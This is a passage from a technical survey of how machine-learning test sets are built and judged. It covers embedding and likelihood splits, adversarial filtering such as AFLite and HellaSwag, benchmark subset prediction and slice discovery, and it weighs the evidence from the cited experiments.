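The encoder in ooDML was a ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and most of the tested networks also started from ImageNet-trained ResNets. The model used to split the data was therefore close to an earlier version of the models being tested. To check for bias, Milbich and colleagues repeated the procedure in an appendix with other pre-trained encoders. The distances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose in very similar ways across encoders, and the team concluded that the procedure is robust to the choice of encoder.

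This check is weaker than it sounds because the search looks for larger distances under each encoder, so a rising curve would be expected from any of them. Two encoders could also produce matching curves while the searches move different classes. Counting how many classes end up on the same side of the split under both encoders would be more informative, as would training networks on one encoder's hardest split and comparing their scores with those on another's.

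In a second appendix, Milbich and colleagues suggest that the distance may lose sensitivity at high values. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the distance was 349 from birds to cars, 359 from birds to products and 386 from cars to products. They found it suspicious that such different pairs had such similar distances.

### Reserving improbable sentences

For text, a language model offers a scale that needs no clusters or distances. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, reasoned that any system for processing language has to cope with rare sentences after learning mostly from common ones. They gave each sentence x, made up of the words w₁ to w_n, the score

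s(x) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(w_n | w₁, …, w_n₋₁)

according to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The lowest-scoring sentences became the test and the others the training data.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset so that its likelihoods would reflect how rare a sentence was among sentences of the relevant kind. To avoid scoring sentences that GPT-2 had already trained on, they split the data into three parts, fine-tuned on two and scored the third, and repeated this for each part. In another version, they left GPT-2 unchanged and put a short description of the task before each sentence.

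Long sentences tend to get low likelihood scores because each word adds a negative number. A plain likelihood split is therefore partly a split by length. To control for this, Godbole and Jia grouped sentences of similar length and put the least likely share of each group in the test set. They also considered perplexity, which averages over the words, but it overcorrected and put short sentences in the test set.

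Their main dataset was Spider, in which a model translates English questions into database queries. They swapped some examples so that every element of a test query also occurred in training. The table gives the percentage of queries that each of two models got exactly right. They did not use T5-base, a Google model, to make the splits.

| Test set | T5-base | GPT-2 medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
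| Random | 78.6 | 69.3 | 9.3 |
| Least likely, fine-tuned GPT-2 medium | 66.0 | 57.2 | 8.8 |
| Same, controlling for length | 71.3 | 59.9 | 11.4 |
| Least likely, unchanged GPT-2 medium | 60.6 | 50.9 | 9.7 |
| Same, controlling for length | 73.5 | 64.5 | 9.0 |
| Least likely, fine-tuned GPT-2 large | 61.8 | 53.7 | 8.1 |
| Longest questions | 50.0 | 39.9 | 10.1 |

In the main version, T5 lost 12.6 points and GPT-2 lost 12.1, so the gap between them barely changed. Godbole and Jia cite this as evidence that a likelihood split doesn't penalise the model used to create it, whereas adversarial filtering does. Controlling for length increased the gap by about two points with the fine-tuned scorer but not with the one that wasn't fine-tuned, so there is no consistent sign of a penalty.

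The splits differ from a random split in query difficulty as well as vocabulary. In the version with unchanged GPT-2, 25% of the development examples needed queries from the hardest of Spider's four levels, compared with 16% in the random split, even though GPT-2 had scored only the questions. The harder mix explains little of the fall in T5's accuracy. If T5 had kept its random-split accuracy at each level, its score would have fallen from 80.6% to 77.2%, but it scored 64.8%.

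One control reversed the split, training on the improbable sentences and testing on the probable ones. T5 then scored 83.9% on Spider, better than on the random split. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, ELECTRA-large scored 82.6% on the likelihood split, 91.0% on the random split and 96.7% on the reversed one. Reversing a split doesn't change any symmetric distance between its two parts, such as the Fréchet distance, so an evaluator can't tell from a large distance alone whether a split will be harder than a random one.

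Godbole and Jia also made splits with GPT-2 large instead of GPT-2 medium. The scores from the two fine-tuned models correlated at 0.96, and the resulting test sets differed in 16% of their examples. T5 lost another 4.2 points on the new test set, while most models' results on the other versions of the split changed by a point or two. The two GPT-2 models differ only in size, so the comparison doesn't show which examples a model trained on other data would select.

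*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a reworded statement is to a language model. A check on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, supported this use, and the main conclusions held when counts of short word sequences replaced perplexity. Such counts would be an easy second way to choose the test examples in a likelihood split, and a person can look at them to see why a sentence scored as rare.

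### What transfer between models shows

If a split made with one model is hard for another, the held-out examples may be hard for any system trained on the rest, or the two models may organise their inputs in the same way and so fail to generalise across the same gaps. In the second case, a third kind of model might have no trouble with the split but fail on a different one that neither of the first two would produce.

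Transfer between models is more informative when the models are less alike. Züfle and colleagues used four language models: BERT, from 2018; a smaller version of BERT; HateBERT, which is BERT trained further on abusive Reddit comments; and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They acknowledge that all four have similar structures and pre-training data. They also trained all four on the same posts and labels before the clustering. In Li and colleagues' experiments with image networks, representations were most alike when the networks shared both data and task. The 12 pairings of a split with a model that didn't produce it are therefore far from independent confirmations.

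T5 and GPT-2 differ more, in architecture as well as in pre-training data and objective. The steady gap between them on Spider suggests that the split is fair for ranking them, since GPT-2's score would fall further than T5's if the split targeted a weakness that only GPT-2 had. But the steady gap doesn't rule out a shared weakness, which would lower both scores together and leave the gap unchanged.

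Human performance helps to separate the explanations, because people didn't learn from the same web pages by the same method. About a tenth of the SNLI examples have labels from five annotators, which Godbole and Jia used to estimate human accuracy. It fell 5.1 points, from 88.7% on the random splits to 83.6% on the likelihood split, while ELECTRA-large fell 8.4 points and RoBERTa-large 8.1. So more than half of the models' fall seems to come from sentences that are harder for people too, or whose labels are doubtful. The other three points or so are specific to the models and are about the same for both, despite their different pre-training objectives, which fits a modest weakness that the models share.

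Transfer also doesn't measure differences that a split spreads evenly across both parts, like the cracks. If every model in a grid misses them, the grid will look just as consistent.

### Splits from 2025 and 2026

Recent projects still tend to split with a single encoder. For a classifier of moth species, *Bridging Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification Through Expert-Informed Adaptation* (2025) describes clustering the photographs of each species with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, shuffling the clusters and moving whole clusters to the test set. An encoder trained on everyday objects may well group moths by background or pose rather than by fine differences in wing pattern. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes an experiment on celebrity photographs that uses six clusters from the encoder DINOv2 as stand-ins for distribution shifts.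 Chemists and biologists have their own versions of these splits for molecules and proteins, such as the one in *ReLaG* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026).

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) applies similar ideas to models that write programs. In one split, models train on programs within a certain radius and are tested on those outside it. The distance from each test program to its nearest training program is larger than in an ordinary split, but measurements like this confirm only that a split followed its rule.

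Embedding distance has also been used to evaluate reasoning models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 44,785 problems from several benchmarks, most of them mathematical, and grouped them with a sentence encoder and k-means. They took the 2,000 problems nearest to the centre of one cluster and trained two Qwen2.5 models on them, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Then they sorted the other problems into five bins by distance from that centre and drew 80 from each. The larger model's gain over its version before this training shrank from 7.25 points in the nearest bin to 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 in the next three, and became a loss of 2.5 points in the farthest. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points in the nearest bin to a loss of 3.75 in the farthest.

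Each bin has 80 problems, so the 2.5-point loss at the end is a difference of two problems, which is weak evidence on its own. The steady decline in both models is more convincing. It is less clear what the distance measured, because one benchmark consists of healthcare exam questions and the far bins may simply contain other subjects. Chen and colleagues point out that the boundaries could have fallen elsewhere with another encoder or distance measure.

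In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing that worry. They asked whether a model can learn an attribute such as "has four legs" from animals and recognise it in furniture. They had images of 1,854 kinds of object, with yes-or-no labels for 211 attributes, and trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of four image encoders. They also used the embeddings from one of these encoders, Swin-V2, to split the objects into 100 clusters. For comparison, they made another split using human-assigned categories, such as "container", and kept each category entirely on one side. The scores in the table are F1 values minus what random guessing would get.

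| Tested encoder | Random split | Swin-V2 clusters | Human categories | Loss on clusters | Loss on categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 | 8.9 | 18.1 |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 5.7 | 12.9 |
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 39.9 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 5.0 | 10.4 |

The cluster split is harder than the random one for all four encoders, which differ from each other more than the BERT-family models do. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, while Swin-V2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the 2023 grid that an embedding split can capture difficulty that isn't specific to one model.

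Swin-V2 loses the most on its own clusters, but it also loses the most on the human categories, where no encoder influenced the split. Its loss on the clusters is 49% of its loss on the categories, compared with 40% to 48% for the other models. Most of its extra loss on the clusters therefore comes from its greater trouble with unfamiliar kinds of object, not from a penalty for being the selecting model.

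The column of human categories matters most for finding hidden weaknesses. Every encoder did much worse on the human categories than on the clusters, so an evaluator with only the cluster split would have seen less than half of the loss. Some of the difference comes from size, because the human categories are broader (53 instead of 100) and some attributes occur almost entirely within one of them. Fircă and colleagues also tried between 10 and 400 clusters and preferred 100 because it gave the highest scores while still preventing most of the leakage between related objects. They consider this a good compromise, since a test is of little use if nothing in the training data prepares a model for it, but an evaluator looking for failures might choose differently.

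They used only one encoder to make the clusters, so their study varies the tested model but not the selecting one. For an example of varying the selecting model, one has to look at another problem, scoring unfamiliar inputs. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) recomputes its results with three other encoders, keeping every detector setting unchanged. CLIP has a different training objective from the original encoder but the same architecture and embedding size, while a ResNet-50 also differs in architecture. The sign of the main correlation stayed the same in 62 to 64 of 66 cases, depending on the encoder. The same design would work for dataset splits.

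*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) describes a split as two functions, c and f. The function c turns each example into a representation, and f selects which representations to hold out, so an evaluator can replace one function without changing the other. The paper applies this to predicting where road users will go, using about 45,000 traffic scenes from Waymo. In one benchmark, c is the number of road users that don't affect the self-driving car, and in another it is a score for safety relevance. In both, f holds out the top 15%. In a third benchmark, c describes the road map with a fixed mathematical formula for graphs, and f holds out the most cleanly separated clusters.

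Trying several representations also guards against reading too much into one result. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated OLMo2 and OPT language models on several shifted test sets throughout fine-tuning. After removing the effect of ordinary performance, it found that whether doing well on one shifted test set went with doing well or badly on another depended on the model. A good score on a split made with one encoder is therefore poor evidence about a split made with another. Each additional split needs no new labels, but it requires retraining the tested model because the training data changes too.

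## Selecting test items by how earlier models answered them

Adversarial filtering discards the items that a model answers correctly and keeps the rest as a harder test, unlike a split by embedding or likelihood, which doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. Researchers began using adversarial filtering in 2018, when models were scoring well on new benchmarks by exploiting clues that the question writers had left by accident.

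### The AFLite algorithm

The most studied version is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to clean up a set of questions such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", where a model has to decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote the questions, and 53,000 passed a first round of human checks before the filtering began.

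1. Fine-tune a language model, in this case RoBERTa, on a small part of the data (6,000 questions) and discard that part.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining question into an embedding.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and record its predictions for all the other questions. Do this 64 times with new random draws.
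4. Score each question i by how often the classifiers got it right:

p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i

5. Remove the 500 highest-scoring questions, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the questions that remain. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500, or when too few questions are left to train on.

AFLite removed about three quarters of the questions, leaving 12,282. In one removed question, a monkey plays with some balls and ignores some blocks because he found "them" exciting. A classifier can match the positive word "exciting" to the toy the monkey likes without understanding the scene. Sakaguchi and colleagues point out that counting words would hardly detect this pattern.

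AFLite starts from embeddings but treats their blind spots very differently from an embedding split. If the task in the circuit board example is to spot cracks, the classifiers will do best by always answering "intact", because cracks are rare and the embeddings carry no information about them. Intact boards then get perfect scores and AFLite removes them 500 at a time, while cracked boards score zero and stay. In a large enough pool, this continues until the two kinds are about equally common and always answering "intact" is no better than chance. The tested model, which errs on 40% of cracked boards and 10% of the rest, would have an error rate of 25% on this test, compared with 11.5% on the pool and 19% in deployment. AFLite can raise the share of cracks because it also uses the labels, so it can do this only for differences that somebody has labelled.

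### Other filtered benchmarks

*SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a scene. Each question offers the real ending and three wrong ones written by a language model. A group of classifiers learned to tell real endings from machine-written ones, and the procedure replaced the machine-written endings they spotted easily until their accuracy settled. The best models of the time scored below 60%, and people scored 88%. BERT, a stronger language model, soon scored above 86%.

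*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019) investigated how BERT had solved the earlier SWAG benchmark. BERT still got 74.8% right when shown only the four endings without the scene, so it was largely recognising machine-written text. The classifiers used for filtering were too simple to detect this style and had left it in. A filter removes only the shortcuts it can exploit itself, so a more capable tested model may find others and get an inflated score.

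Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag, using a better text generator and BERT-Large as the filter. People scored 95.6% on it. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best result of any model, ahead of OpenAI's first GPT at 41.7%, so the filter model doesn't always score lowest. One reason may be that human reviewers replaced endings that seemed realistic, which was accompanied by a rise in BERT's score. In a separate comparison on how-to articles, before any human review, BERT-Large scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base was the filter and 41% when BERT-Large was the filter. HellaSwag has stayed in use for years. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) finds it in the reports on GPT-4, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, and criticises it for nonsensical text and for answers that a model can infer without reading the prompt.

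*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) applied a stricter rule to images. AFLite removes the easiest items, but the paper's dataset, ImageNet-A, keeps only images that the filter gets wrong. For example, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies and ran two versions of the ResNet-50 network on them. Both versions misclassified 8,925 of the photographs. Limiting how often the same confusion could appear reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full set has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used for filtering, got about 2% of them right, whereas ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on the usual images of the same classes.

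Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that image networks have shared weaknesses. This is convincing because people get about 90% of the images right, so the difficulty doesn't come from bad labels or unrecognisable pictures. But the 2% doesn't measure how common such failures are, because the first filter removed nine in ten of the dragonfly photographs.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran AFLite with embeddings from three models on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from the likelihood splits. The tested models were also trained on the filtered data. The small table shows their accuracy in per cent and gives a first idea of how much depends on the filter.

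| Tested | No filter | ESIM+GloVe filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Stronger filters make the test harder for every model. The smaller training set explains little of this, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. The models stay in the same order, but RoBERTa leads BERT by 9.6 points when BERT is the filter and by 5.6 when RoBERTa is, which suggests that each model loses extra accuracy when it is the filter. Human accuracy also drops, by up to 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may remove items that are simply easy, along with those that contain an accidental clue.

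### Eighteen filters on four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran a much larger version of this grid, with 18 models that each served as both a filter and a tested model. All were pretrained transformers, from families such as BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, with about 18 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, contain multiple-choice commonsense questions.

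A modified version of AFLite filters only the test data. Its linear classifiers are trained only on training examples, and each round removes every test item that at least 75% of them classify correctly. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test set. The models that supplied the embeddings were fine-tuned on a tenth of the training data, or on 5,000 examples for the commonsense datasets, while the tested models were fine-tuned separately on nearly all of the training data. So when RoBERTa-Large is tested on items filtered with RoBERTa-Large embeddings, the two models share the same pretraining but not the same fine-tuning.

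Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the items left by the strongest filter, the large version of DeBERTa v3, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. SNLI scores fell almost as far. Most models stayed well above chance on the commonsense datasets, perhaps because they had been weaker on those tasks to begin with, which left the classifiers fewer items to remove.

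The 18 models ranked in a different order under almost every filter, and on MNLI and SNLI the strongest filters distorted the order most. Models did particularly badly on tests filtered by a model that shared their pretrained base. All but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places from their rank on the full test, and none rose. The calculation with models X and Y predicts this penalty. Likelihood splits, which ignore whether answers are correct, showed no consistent sign of it.

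Filtering also made the scores depend more on labels that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item entered the dataset only if at least three agreed. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test but 73.2% on the items that survived the strongest filter. The items removed in the first round had agreement of about 91%, whichever filter was used. Some of the surviving items may be difficult, some ambiguous and some mislabelled, and accuracy does not distinguish between these cases. A model can lose points for an answer that two of the five people also gave. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers.

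### How much of the reshuffling is noise

Random variation explains part of the instability, as Phang and colleagues also say. As filters get stronger, every model more or less guesses on more of the surviving items, so the scores bunch together just above chance and small random differences reorder them. Suppose 1,000 items survive and two models each get about 40% right. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If eighteen models are spread evenly between 35% and 45%, neighboring models are only about 0.6 points apart, so a model could easily move several places by luck. The commonsense datasets fit this account because scores there stayed higher and stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

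Noise can't account for the penalty on models that share the filter's base. On average, noise lowers the top-ranked models, which can't rise, but a model in the middle of the ranking should rise about as often as it falls, and none of the models that share the filter's base rose. An evaluator can therefore attribute much of the general reshuffling to small differences in score, which error bars would reveal, but error bars don't correct for the penalty on the filter's own family.

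All 18 models are small by today's standards and most use similar architectures, so the grid doesn't show how large the penalty would be for current models from different companies. In leaderboard studies, Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that those models' errors overlap considerably, so they could well lose points on items filtered using each other's answers too.

### Items that people write to fool a model

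An evaluator can ask people to write new items while a model answers them live, and reward the writers when the model gets one wrong. As with filtering an existing dataset, items are selected by how the model answers them, but the writers can produce items that the dataset doesn't contain.

Phang and colleagues tested their models on two datasets made this way. For ANLI, which uses the same task as MNLI, writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and versions of RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. After training on ordinary data, about half of the tested models performed at chance (one third correct) on items from the first round. On items from the later rounds, nearly all did, except for the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the later items, so it favored particular wrong answers, presumably the ones its earlier versions had given.

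In AdversarialQA, people wrote questions about a passage against three models of increasing strength: BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Questions written against stronger models were harder for every tested model, though almost all the tested models could still answer some of them. Only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were both tested and used to collect questions, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about how much lower a model scores on questions written against it. For both methods, they recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging how hard such a dataset is by the score of the model that helped to make it.

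### Filtering with several models

One remedy is to filter items with several models and hold out at least one other to check whether the items are hard for it too. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* (Baldini, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) did this for BBNLI, a test of social bias. Each item pairs a factual statement, for instance about the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, with a sweeping claim about one of the groups. The statement never proves or disproves the claim, so the right answer is always "neutral", and any other answer may indicate bias. Models had become too good at the original test for it to reveal much.

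The team made new versions of the claims by masking words and having BERT fill them in. They ran ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART, but not ALBERT, on the results and kept the items that at least one of the three got wrong. This left about 5,200 distinct claims, and a manual review discarded 28% of them as incoherent or irrelevant. Two people then labelled the bias in each remaining claim and dropped those on which they disagreed. Average accuracy over the four models fell from about 95% on the original test to 57.5% on the new one. ALBERT scored 68.9%, RoBERTa about 67%, BART 60.2% and ELECTRA 33.8%.

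ALBERT's result shows that the items are hard for a model that was not used to select them, which a filter model's score could not show. The manual review also deals with some of the doubtful labels. Using more filters would not do that by itself. Phang and colleagues suggest combining filters to reduce the penalty and steady the rankings, but they note that every filter they tried favoured items with low annotator agreement.

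The comparison between ALBERT and the others is still unfair. The filter removed every claim that ELECTRA, RoBERTa and BART all answered correctly, so it removed any claim that only ALBERT got wrong but kept those that only one of the filter models got wrong. This rule alone may explain ALBERT's first place. It also gives the filter model that makes the most mistakes the most influence over which claims remain, which probably explains part of ELECTRA's very low score.

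To rank models fairly, an evaluator would have to keep all of them, and preferably their close relatives, out of the filter. Even then, a model whose errors overlap more with those of the filter models would lose more points. Rotating the held-out model is an easier check. If each of the four models scores much higher on the version it didn't help to filter, the penalty for being in the filter is large, and the evaluator knows not to trust small differences. ALBERT's results are still not very independent evidence, because it is a close relative of BERT and RoBERTa.

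### Small subsets that stand for a whole benchmark

Records of earlier models' answers can also make a test shorter without making it harder. Running one 176-billion-parameter model on the HELM benchmark took 4,200 hours of GPU time, so evaluators have a strong incentive to use fewer items. In one common method, the evaluator clusters the items by which earlier models got them right, runs the new model on one item per cluster, and weights each result by the size of the cluster. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) added item response theory, the model of ability and difficulty used earlier to adjust error overlap, and reported that 100 selected items are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU's 14,000 questions.

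Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. They treated some models as old, with every answer known, and the others as new, with answers to only 50 items, and measured how far each method's estimate was from the new model's true score. In one setting, they split the models at random. In the other, the old models were the worst half and the new ones the best 30%, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

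| Method, using 50 items | Random groups | New models better |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| One item per cluster, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| One item per cluster, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| GP-IRT, from tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Most methods beat a plain average when the old and new models are alike, but almost all do worse than a plain average when the new models are better. In that case, the methods that rely on regression are off by about 13 points, mainly because the regression learns how 50 answers relate to a full score from models that are all weaker than the one it has to predict. Item selection isn't the main cause, since regression does just as badly with random items.

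Zhang and colleagues found that nearly every method had larger estimation errors for new models whose mistakes overlapped less with those of earlier models, even after controlling for model accuracy. Simply averaging scores on randomly chosen items did not show this pattern.

Clustering can misjudge a new model when earlier models share a weakness. Suppose every earlier model fails the same 200 items in a benchmark of 1,000. Those items have identical records, so they end up in one cluster, represented by a single item. If a new model can solve half of them, its true score includes 100 of the 200, but the estimate will include all or none, an error of 10 percentage points either way. Other methods may leave such items out altogether. For example, DISCO, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention, selects the items on which earlier models disagree most, so it could miss a shared blind spot that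 leads all of them to give the same wrong answer.

AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that beat the plain average in both settings. It starts with a random sample of n items out of N and uses the old models' answers only to correct for an unlucky draw:

estimate = sample score + ((N − n)/N) × (predicted score on the rest − predicted score on the sample)

If a new model gets 80% on a sample of 50 items from a test of 1,000, and its predicted score was 75% on those items but 70% on the other 950, the sample was probably a bit easy. The corrected estimate for the full test is 80 − 0.95 × 5 = 75.25%. Poor predictions make the correction less useful, but they don't bias the result in large samples. The advantage over a plain average was modest for better models (4.0 against 4.6) and nearly disappeared with 200 items.

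In Zhang and colleagues' averages, random sampling with twice as many items beats every other method when new models are better than the old ones, but not when they are alike. For better models, a plain average of 100 random items was off by 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. For similar models, it was off by 3.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the best method with 50, although the paper concludes that the larger random sample wins there too. Since an evaluator seldom knows in advance how similar a new model will be, a larger random sample is the safer choice where the budget allows it.

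*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends this work to cases where the earlier models didn't all answer the same questions. It compares models by embeddings of their answers instead of by lists of right and wrong answers. The encoder that produces these embeddings becomes another selecting model. If it gives a correct answer and a subtly wrong one nearly the same embedding, the method can't use the difference.

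### Predicting scores on whole benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict how a model will do on benchmarks it hasn't taken, from its scores on those it has. Their method, BenchPress, therefore selects whole benchmarks and not items within them. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. For percentage scores s, they convert each one to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100, standardise it within its benchmark, and predict the missing ones as

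x̂_mb = overall mean + offset of model m + offset of benchmark b + u_m · v_b

where u_m and v_b are lists of two numbers that the method fits for each model and each benchmark. Two numbers turned out to predict hidden scores better than longer lists. The main pattern in the completed table is general ability, and a second one separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics towards the other.

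To imitate a new release, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models and predicted each one's scores using only the models released before it. The median error was 9.2 points when they had one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten. These errors are not directly comparable with the much larger 13-point errors that Zhang and colleagues found for better models, because BenchPress uses full scores on several benchmarks, each based on many items, and a few large misses raise an average but have little effect on a median.

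The decline to 2.6 is also partly an artefact, because the calculation counts the scores it was given as predictions with zero error. The models in the table have 31 known scores on average. If ten of those count as having zero error, the median of all 31 is only the sixth smallest of the 21 real errors, so the typical error on a benchmark that the model hasn't taken must be larger.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a benchmark is still useful when its score can be predicted, since running it can show where a model fails. This matters most for hidden weaknesses. BenchPress relies on new models following the patterns of earlier ones, so it tends to predict a normal score for a model with an unusual gap in its abilities. If earlier models all had the same gap, their scores already reflect it and the prediction may be accurate, but it won't show which items the models fail or why.

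## Searching for weaknesses with one encoder or with two

An evaluator can learn where a model fails by comparing its error rates on different kinds of input. For example, skin-cancer classifiers can perform differently on photographs in which a doctor has marked the lesion with a pen. Comparing error rates is easy if someone recorded which photographs have a mark, but people rarely record a detail before they suspect that it matters. In slice discovery, the evaluator works without such records, searching an embedding space for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which the model makes unusually many mistakes.

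### Clustering a model's errors

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared four slice-discovery methods. Their own, PlaneSpot, works on one class at a time.

1. Run the classifier on labelled test images of the class. For each image, keep the activations of the last hidden layer and the classifier's confidence in the correct answer.
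2. Compress the activations to two numbers, in a way that keeps similar images close together.
3. Add the confidence as a third number, with a small weight.
4. Cluster the images by these three numbers.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

A cluster of 40 images with 30 errors scores 0.75 × 30 = 22.5, so it ranks above a cluster of 400 images with 60 errors, which scores 0.15 × 60 = 9. A person then looks through the top clusters and tries to identify what the images in each one have in common.

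The confidence in step 3 helps a lot. In a tuning round with 20 classifiers, PlaneSpot found 57% of the slices without the confidence and 95% when it was given a weight of 0.025. But grouping images by how badly the classifier did on them can also suggest a weakness that doesn't exist. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures that show zebras with people. A method that gathers misclassified images may return only the other 10%, and an evaluator who sees only those could easily conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

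The remedy is to collect new images that fit the description and measure accuracy on those. Plumb and colleagues propose comparing slice-discovery methods this way, by having people describe the clusters and then checking each description on new images.

### Tests with planted slices

Measuring how many slices a method misses requires a classifier whose weaknesses are already known. Plumb and colleagues made synthetic images of coloured shapes and trained classifiers to say whether an image contained a square. For each classifier, they chose one to three slices, such as striped squares with text on a speckled background, and mislabelled every training image in them. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the slices and almost always wrong inside them.

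Let T be a planted slice and S a cluster that a method returns. The precision of S is the share of its images that belong to T:

precision(S) = |S ∩ T| / |S|

A cluster counts towards T if its precision is at least 80%, and the method has found T if all such clusters together contain at least 80% of T's images. A second experiment used photographs from COCO, with slices such as elephants with people. Both thresholds were 50% in that experiment because photographs are harder. The table gives the average percentage of planted slices that each method found.

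| Method | Embedding | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Separate, adversarially robust network | 43 | 9 |
| Spotlight | Tested classifier | 79 | 14 |
| Domino | CLIP | 64 | 38 |
| PlaneSpot | Tested classifier, compressed to two numbers | 88 | 48 |

On photographs, even the best method missed about half of the slices, despite the easier thresholds. All four methods did worse when a classifier had several slices, and they often merged two slices into one cluster. The embedding usually wasn't the cause. Plumb and colleagues looked at the two-dimensional plots for ten cases where PlaneSpot had merged slices badly, and in eight they could easily tell the slices apart.

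A person with the plot can therefore do better than the clustering algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise a tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with. The plot suggested that the classifier did just as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, but worse on tench underwater.

Planting slices with wrong labels makes them easier to find with methods that use the classifier's own activations. A classifier can be wrong on nearly every image in a slice and right on nearly every other image only if it can recognise the slice, so its activations must separate the slice from the rest of the class. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's activations in Domino, Domino's success rate on synthetic images rose from 64% to 80%.

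A classifier that can't tell cracked boards from intact ones has the opposite problem, and the percentages in the table are probably too optimistic for weaknesses like that. Plumb and colleagues do not settle whether planted slices resemble natural ones. They also tried leaving the slice out of the training data instead of mislabelling it, but none of the 50 attempts produced the intended weaknesses.

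### Weaknesses that form no cluster

In the circuit board example, cracks are equally common everywhere in the embedding space, so every cluster has the same expected error rate of 11.5%, however the evaluator draws the boundaries. The observed rates will vary by chance. With 100 clusters of 100 photographs each, the worst would typically show about 20% errors. The evaluator might work out what the photographs in that cluster have in common, but the error rate would drop back to about 11.5% on new photographs of the same kind.

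Cracked boards are 5% of the pool but 17% of the errors (0.02/0.115), because the tested model errs on 40% of them. Someone who looks through 100 randomly chosen errors will see about 17 cracked boards and may well notice the pattern. Clustering by this embedding doesn't help, and can make the pattern harder to see by scattering the cracked boards over 100 clusters.

Other embeddings might do better. If an encoder places cracked boards together, they form a cluster whose 40% error rate would stand out. It is hard to know in advance which encoder will do this. All four methods in the synthetic tests, whatever embedding they used, were less likely to find a slice defined partly by whether the square was above or below the middle of the image. But an evaluator can compare two encoders and look for inputs that only one of them separates.

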